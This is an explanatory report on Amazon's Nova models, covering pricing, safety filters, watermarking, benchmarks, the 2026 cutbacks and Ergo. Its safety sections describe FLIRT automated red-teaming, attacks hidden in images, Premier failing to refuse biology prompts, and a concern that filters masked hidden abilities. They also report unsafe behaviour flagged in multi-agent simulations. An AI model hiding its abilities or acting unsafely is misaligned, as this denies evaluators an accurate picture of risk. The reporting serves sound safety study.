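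### Adapting the models to a business

Customers could fine-tune Micro, Lite or Pro on Bedrock to create a private version of the model. Lite and Pro could learn from images and video as well as text. By August 2026, AWS charged the same token prices for customized Nova models as for the originals.

Distillation could lower the cost. The job in the table would cost $14.40 with Pro and $1.08 with Lite. A company that could train Lite to match Pro on one narrow task would pay about a thirteenth as much each time, plus the one-off cost of training. The saving disappears if Lite's mistakes are expensive for people to correct.

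Amazon connected Nova to Bedrock Knowledge Bases, a tool that finds relevant passages in a customer's own documents and adds them to each prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This works better than fine-tuning for facts that change every week, because the customer can update a document without retraining the model. The customer pays for the added passages as input tokens.

Neither the press release nor AWS's launch post mentioned copyright indemnity, a seller's promise to defend customers if someone sues them over a model's output. Buyers had to check AWS's contract terms to learn what protection they had. This mattered because Amazon had not named the licensed or public sources in Nova's training data, so customers could not judge the risk themselves.

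### Filters, watermarks and labels

Amazon trained the understanding models to refuse harmful requests and added separate filters. One filter checks each prompt for malicious or illegal material and for attempts to get around the model's training. Another checks the answer before the user receives it. In *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, Amazon explains that it can respond to new threats faster by changing a filter than by retraining a model.

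Canvas and Reel also put an invisible watermark in every image and video frame they generate. Amazon designed the image watermark to survive rotation, resizing, flipping and color inversion, and the video watermark to survive a common form of compression. It promised a public detection tool soon after launch. Canvas also attaches C2PA metadata, a standard label in the image file that records where the image came from. Anyone can remove this label, for instance by taking a screenshot, so the watermark is a useful backup.

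The watermark detector gives a confidence score, which reflects how much someone has edited the image, and Amazon published no detection rates in the technical report. The press release's claim that watermarking allows people to "always" trace an image's source is therefore too strong.

Amazon also issued AI Service Cards, which describe a model's intended uses and limitations. A later card for Premier includes one of the few figures on everyday safety. In a private Amazon test of about 2,400 harmful prompts on subjects such as self-harm and violence, Nova models responded safely to more than 90% on average.

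### Safety tests without results

Amazon's own red team developed more than 300 techniques for getting prohibited answers out of the models. The team tried them alone and in combination, in several languages, and with both text and images. In one kind of attack, a tester hides a harmful instruction in a harmless-looking picture.

Amazon automated some of this work with a method called FLIRT. People first write prompts that may cause a harmful answer, and a language model writes variations on them. The system keeps the variations that succeed and uses them as examples for the next round, so the attacks improve as the test continues. Amazon used the same method to look for false refusals, in which a model rejects a harmless request.

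Four outside groups tested the models as well:

- **ActiveFence**, a content-safety company, wrote more than 9,700 hostile prompts in 20 categories, including hate speech, extremism and political misinformation.
- **Deloitte**, the consulting firm, tested for knowledge that could help someone misuse biology.
- **The Gomes Group**, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, tested for chemical risks.
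- **Nemesys Insights**, a firm that assesses national security risks, ran exercises on radiological and nuclear risks with eight experts.

The technical report describes these tests but gives no success rate for the 300 techniques and no scores for the public safety benchmarks it lists, such as RealToxicityPrompts. It does give pages of benchmark scores for mathematics, video and tool use. Customers could see that Amazon had put real effort into testing, but they couldn't tell whether Nova was safer than Claude or GPT-4o.

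### What the later evaluation of Premier found

Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, two months after the first Nova models went on sale. It sets a "critical threshold" for each of three dangers:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** a model gives a non-expert enough help, beyond what is publicly available, to reliably produce and use such a weapon.
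- **Cyberattacks:** a model enables a moderately skilled person to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them.
- **Automated AI research:** a model can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of new models that pose severe risks.

Amazon set three thresholds and promised not to release a model above any of them without suitable safeguards. In Nova Premier's model card of 30 April 2025, Amazon (2025) placed the model below all three. Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) published details of the company's evaluation in July, in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*. They judged Premier safe to release, though some of their evidence is less reassuring than that conclusion.

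The biology results are the most worrying because they show that Premier's refusals were unreliable in the area where they mattered most. Nemesys gave Premier 120 prompts and had experts rate its responses. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected another 18%, and answered the other 78 directly. Those 78 included 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused, a failure rate of 61%. Nemesys concluded from this limited study that Premier routinely showed a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold. That is consistent with Amazon's verdict, because the threshold requires much more than accurate answers.

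Premier showed more knowledge of cybersecurity than Pro but solved no more "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. Krishna and colleagues describe six attempts in detail, and Premier found the text in only the simplest. They suggest that safety training, rather than lack of skill, often made it stop early, and in one case a content filter blocked the attack. If they are right, the test partly measured Premier's safeguards and understated what it could do without them. Amazon also told Stanford that Premier scored about 80% on the company's private capture-the-flag benchmark. That score is high given that Premier failed five of the six examples, though the examples may have been harder.

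METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the tests of automated research. It looked at transcripts of six programming tasks and found that every solution either didn't work or was much worse than the reference solution. METR agreed that Premier had not crossed the threshold. But filters had been active during a separate set of simulated scenarios, so METR recommended repeating some of those tests without the filters to rule out that the model was hiding abilities. In Amazon's own simulations, several copies of a model worked together or competed. Automated judges flagged 32.2% of the Premier copies for possibly unsafe behavior, compared with 17.4% of the Pro copies. Amazon reviewed the behavior and found that none of it crossed a threshold.

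METR's role stayed limited for the next-generation Nova 2.0 Lite. It again found no breach of the research threshold, but it relied mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied, according to *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026).

### How much Amazon disclosed compared with other companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they make public. The average was about 41 points, and Amazon was in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36. Amazon's score fell two points from 2024, while OpenAI's fell 14 and Meta's fell 29. The researchers had changed many of the questions, so these drops don't come only from changes in the companies' behavior.

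Stanford CRFM gave Amazon credit for listing the risks it considered for Premier, its thresholds and its safeguards. Amazon got no point for publishing risk results, because it gave no numbers on fairness, robustness or privacy. Amazon also lost points for not showing how much its safeguards reduced harmful answers, and for withholding the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests.

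Amazon named its outside evaluators and said it paid them, but it did not disclose the terms of their work. Such terms can determine whether an evaluator may publish a finding the developer dislikes. Amazon's staff wrote the report that contains Nemesys's and METR's conclusions about Premier.

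## How was Nova received, and did Amazon keep its promises?

Independent tests put Nova Pro slightly below the leading models of late 2024. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked 20 models in a review of the year, with scores as of 16 December. Its Quality Index averaged scores on four benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programs). Nova Pro came tenth with 75 points. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, came first with 90.

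The last column below averages the scores in Amazon's own technical report for MMLU, GPQA, MATH and HumanEval. These averages aren't exactly comparable with Artificial Analysis's results, because Artificial Analysis used a harder selection of the GPQA questions and a smaller set of the MATH problems.

| Model | Quality Index | Average from Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81 | 78.8 |
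| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 80 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 78 (August version), 73 (November version) | 76.0 |
| Nova Pro | 75 | 74.6 |

Nova Pro's two figures are almost the same, so Amazon probably did not inflate its scores on these subjects. Amazon's overall results looked better than the index because they also covered video, documents and tool use, where Pro was stronger. The index's four tests cover only knowledge, reasoning and coding, where Pro was weakest. The index also averages scores, so it reflects small losses that Amazon's "equal or better" rule counted as ties.

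The index also makes Pro look like less of a bargain. Artificial Analysis calculates a blended price from three input tokens for every output token, so Pro cost (3 × $0.80 + $3.20)/4 = $1.40 per million tokens and GPT-4o mini cost $0.26. GPT-4o mini scored 73, two points less than Pro, for under a fifth of the price. It couldn't analyze video, but customers with simple text questions had little reason to pay for Pro.

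Free-to-download models were just as close, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B scoring 77. On 6 December, three days after Amazon's launch, *Meta Llama 3.3* (2024), in the newsletter AI News, said Meta's newest model offered Nova Pro's performance at the price of a 70-billion-parameter model.

An early result from LiveBench was less flattering. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training. Bindu Reddy, the head of Abacus.AI, which sponsored the benchmark, reported that Nova scored below a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. AI News' *Olympus has dropped* repeats her criticism without figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. AI News also relayed a more favorable early assessment from Artificial Analysis, that the Nova models, Pro in particular, beat GPT-4o on some benchmarks. Both reports can be true, since Pro could win individual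 tests and still have a mediocre average.

### Were Canvas and Reel up against the best?

Amazon's blind tests compared Canvas and Reel with some fairly weak competitors. Artificial Analysis runs public "arenas" in which users choose between two images or videos, and it converts their votes into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A model rated D points above another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the contests between them.

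In the arena's December 2024 ratings, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 HD had 970 points and the leader, Recraft V3, had 1,161, which means Recraft should beat DALL-E 3 about 75% of the time. In Amazon's test, Canvas won 58% of its comparisons with DALL-E 3, excluding ties. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 58 points, which would give Canvas a rating near 1,030. The fifth-best image model in the arena had 1,088. This estimate is rough because the raters and prompts were different, but beating DALL-E 3 was clearly not enough to make Canvas a leading image model.

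Amazon compared Reel with models from Runway and Luma, but neither company had a model in the video arena's top five in mid-December. Three of those five, Kling 1.5, Hailuo AI and Mochi 1, had come out in September or October, and Amazon published no comparison with them. OpenAI's Sora, which ranked first, went on sale the same month as Reel.

### What developers and journalists thought

Willison, the developer who had struggled with Bedrock's access steps, was impressed by the models themselves. He thought their image handling was solid, and the low cost of describing his whole photo library left him "almost speechless". He had worried that Google might raise Gemini's very low prices, and was relieved that it now had a competitor on price. He concluded that Amazon "may have earned a spot" among the top tier of model providers.

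He based this on a few quick experiments, which he admitted weren't comprehensive. Pro wrote a correct program for loading a data file into a database, but when he gave it the long DARPA budget document, it stopped around page nine and left out some tables. He also praised Amazon as a provider more than he praised Nova's intelligence. Slator, a news site about the translation industry, quotes a post in which he said that Nova models "aren't in the same quality class as Claude". He saw Google's Gemini as their real competition.

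Other developers quoted by Slator were mostly annoyed about access. One thought Amazon had rushed out a competitive model without caring whether anyone could use it. Another dismissed the models for losing "on most of the benchmarks". In Amazon's published comparisons, that was true against Claude if ties count as losses, but not against GPT-4o or Gemini.

The press was less enthusiastic than Willison. The Decoder's *Amazon's new Nova AI models for text, image, and video* judged on launch day that Nova Pro kept up with competitors in several areas but didn't advance the field. That view relied on Amazon's own numbers, but Artificial Analysis's ranking two weeks later supported it.

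The larger disagreement was about whether a cheap model that only kept up with its competitors was worth having. Ben Thompson thought Amazon was betting that AI would become a commodity, in which case it would be. Goldman reported the opposing argument, that developers need quality before they can think about cost, and wondered whether developers would find Nova good enough to switch to.

Artificial Analysis surveyed about 250 developers between March and August 2024, and the results partly support each side. Reasoning quality and price were the two main reasons for choosing a model, and most respondents used or planned to use more than one. Artificial Analysis warned that its own audience might have biased the results. Prices were certainly falling like those of a commodity. GPT-4 had cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by August 2024 GPT-4o mini offered nearly the same quality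 for about 30 cents. But falling prices also helped Nova's competitors, and a low price alone could not keep Amazon ahead for long.

### What Amazon promised for 2025

At the launch, Amazon announced several additions to the Nova family, most with dates. It delivered three of the five listed below roughly as promised.

| Promise | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | First quarter of 2025 | Amazon released it on 30 April, a month late |
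| Speech-to-speech model | First quarter of 2025 | Nova Sonic came out in April, about a week late |
| Two-minute videos from Reel | "Coming months" | Reel 1.1 added them in April 2025 |
| Context window of over 2 million tokens | Early 2025 | Premier and the later Nova 2 models reached 1 million |
| "Any-to-any" model | Mid-2025 | Nova 2 Omni entered a restricted preview on 2 December 2025 |

The missing context window mattered most for video. Pro uses about 10,000 tokens per minute of video, so 1 million tokens would hold 100 minutes and 2 million would hold more than three hours, which would have been useful for Prime Video's season recaps. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted 2 million tokens when Amazon made the promise. In December 2024, Artificial Analysis listed Nova alongside Gemini as having reached 2 million, probably because it mistook the announcement for a finished feature.

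Amazon had promised an any-to-any model that could take in text, images, audio and video and produce any of them. Omni came five months late, and it accepted all four kinds of input but produced only text and images. According to AWS News Feed's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in preview* (2025), only authorized customers and users of Nova Forge, Amazon's service for building custom models, could try it.

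### Premier, the flagship

By the time Premier came out, other developers were selling models that reason step by step before answering. Amazon compared Premier with models that don't, and claimed it was equal or better on about half the benchmarks. Neowin's *Amazon unveils Nova Premier, its most advanced yet underwhelming model* points out that the comparison table left out the newest models from OpenAI and Google.

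Premier wasn't especially cheap either. It cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $12.50 per million output tokens, according to the reference page *Nova Premier*. At those prices, the job of 10 million input and 2 million output tokens that cost $14.40 with Pro would have cost $50 (10 × $2.50 + 2 × $12.50). That is only 17% less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its 2024 price and 11% more than GPT-4o.

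The stronger case for Premier was for training other models. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) reports that Amazon used it to train a version of Pro to choose software tools and call them correctly. The trained Pro was 20% more accurate at these calls than the ordinary one and consistently matched Premier. A customer who could repeat this would pay Premier's prices only while generating training examples, and Pro's prices from then on. Amazon did not explain whether the 20% meant percentage points or a relative gain. Tool use was also already one of Pro's strengths, so other tasks might have gained less.

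### Nova 2

Amazon introduced the second generation of Nova on 2 December 2025, almost a year after the first. Besides Omni, it consisted of Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic for speech, and a preview of Nova 2 Pro. Amazon (2025) also announced two services. Nova Forge let companies add their own data early in a Nova model's training, which customizes the model more deeply than fine-tuning a finished one. Nova Act was for building agents that operate a web browser, and Amazon said early customers' agents completed their tasks 90% of the time.

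Nova 2 Pro could reason before answering, and customers could set how much. In Amazon's tests, it matched or beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16 benchmarks and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18, according to *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The first Pro had done much better against both companies' models a year earlier. Amazon had changed the tests, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that Amazon was catching up with Google or OpenAI. Pro's share of wins and ties rose only against Claude, from less than half to more than half.

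Customers who switched could still gain a lot. AWS News Feed's *Migrate from Amazon Nova 1 to Amazon Nova 2 on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a summary of AWS's migration guide, mentions a 70% cost reduction at the engineering company Siemens and a 39% improvement in accuracy at the security company Trellix, which uses AI to classify threats. AWS had an incentive to pick its most satisfied customers for the guide.

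Nova 2 Pro was slow to leave preview. In April 2026, AWS's page *Amazon*, which lists the company's own models on Bedrock, included Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic but not Nova 2 Pro or Nova 2 Omni.

### The cutbacks of 2026

On 28 July 2026, Business Insider reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Amazon had stopped active work on Premier, Omni, Canvas and Reel. Existing customers could go on using the models, but Amazon would no longer develop them. The Next Web's *Amazon is winding down most of its Nova AI models* reports that staff called this status "keep the lights on". The company had just laid off part of its AGI division and closed its AGI Lab, a research group it had founded in 2024 after hiring people from Adept.

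The freed staff and computing power went to a group named Frontier Model Research, according to The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models*. Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon from the robotics start-up Covariant, led its work on a single new flagship model. Amazon did not deny the change. A spokesperson quoted by 李 in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI*, a Chinese account of the report, said that AI models remained among the company's most important work and that it adjusted its range to customers' needs. Amazon continued to support Nova 2 Lite, Nova 2 Sonic, Forge and Act, but several employees complained of uncertainty about Nova's future.

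AWS's public documents support much of the report, and some predate it. AWS's *Model lifecycle* already showed in May 2026 that Premier, Canvas and Reel were being retired. AWS had moved all three to "Legacy" status in March, which closes a model to new customers and rules out new fine-tuning. After the end-of-life date, requests to the model fail, and customers have to change their own software to use another model.

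| Model from the 2024 launch | Legacy since | End of life |
|---|---|---|
| Premier | 13 March 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| Canvas | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Reel | 30 March 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
| Micro, Lite, Pro | Still active | None announced |

Premier spent less than eleven months as a fully supported product. The *Nova Premier* reference page lists Nova 2 Lite as its replacement, which suggests how quickly a small, newer model could take over a flagship's work. Canvas and Reel lasted almost 22 months, and Nova 2 brought no direct successor to Reel. The lack of a successor fits poorly with Amazon's original explanation of why it needed its own models, which included video generation among the urgent needs.

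AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* confirmed in November 2026 that Canvas, Reel and the first Nova Sonic had reached end of life. The list did not include Premier, although AWS had not publicly withdrawn that model's September end-of-life date. Omni never had an official date, and eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* noted in the summer that Amazon had not announced one. The evidence for Omni's decline is therefore Business Insider's report.

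The three cheap text models released on the first day have lasted longer than the rest of the launch family. AWS's *Nova Pro* still listed that model as active in November 2026. AWS had guaranteed it only until December 2025, so the company could now begin retiring Pro at any time, with at least six months' notice. In April 2026 Pro cost the same $0.80 and $3.20 per million tokens as at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Nova Pro Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The same page gives Pro 13 points on the company's Intelligence Index, which can't be compared with the 75 points of 2024 because the index had switched to different, harder tests.

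### Ergo

Abbeel's group released its model, Ergo, at re:Invent on 1 December 2026, and Amazon did not give it the Nova name. Gillin (2026) explains in *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides a model into many smaller networks and activates only a few for each token, which saves computing power.

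Anyone may download Ergo, modify it and build it into a commercial product, subject to an acceptable use policy, whereas Nova customers had to go through Amazon. On AWS, Ergo costs $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens. The job that cost $14.40 with Nova Pro in 2024 costs $16 with Ergo, which is far more capable and writes about four times as fast.

Amazon published these scores, in percent, against the strongest open-weight model in its comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two leading closed models:

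| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| AutomationBench-AA (agent tasks) | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 |
| FMR-Bench (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 |

DeSantis, the head of Amazon's AI unit, said in his keynote that Ergo was "not quite as good" as the latest closed models but close. The first two rows support his claim, but the private test does not, since Opus 5.5 solved 85% of its tasks and Ergo solved 65%. Amazon considers that kind of test the most objective because its tasks are kept out of Ergo's training data. Ergo was much further behind on scientific work. It did better against other open-weight models, ranking first or second among them on all seven coding benchmarks that Amazon reported.

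Analysts recognized Amazon's 2024 strategy. In *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026), Jason Anderson of Moor Insights & Strategy said Amazon had decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester thought Ergo gave customers an alternative to Chinese open-weight models and kept Amazon "in the model game", but said it "doesn't leapfrog anyone".
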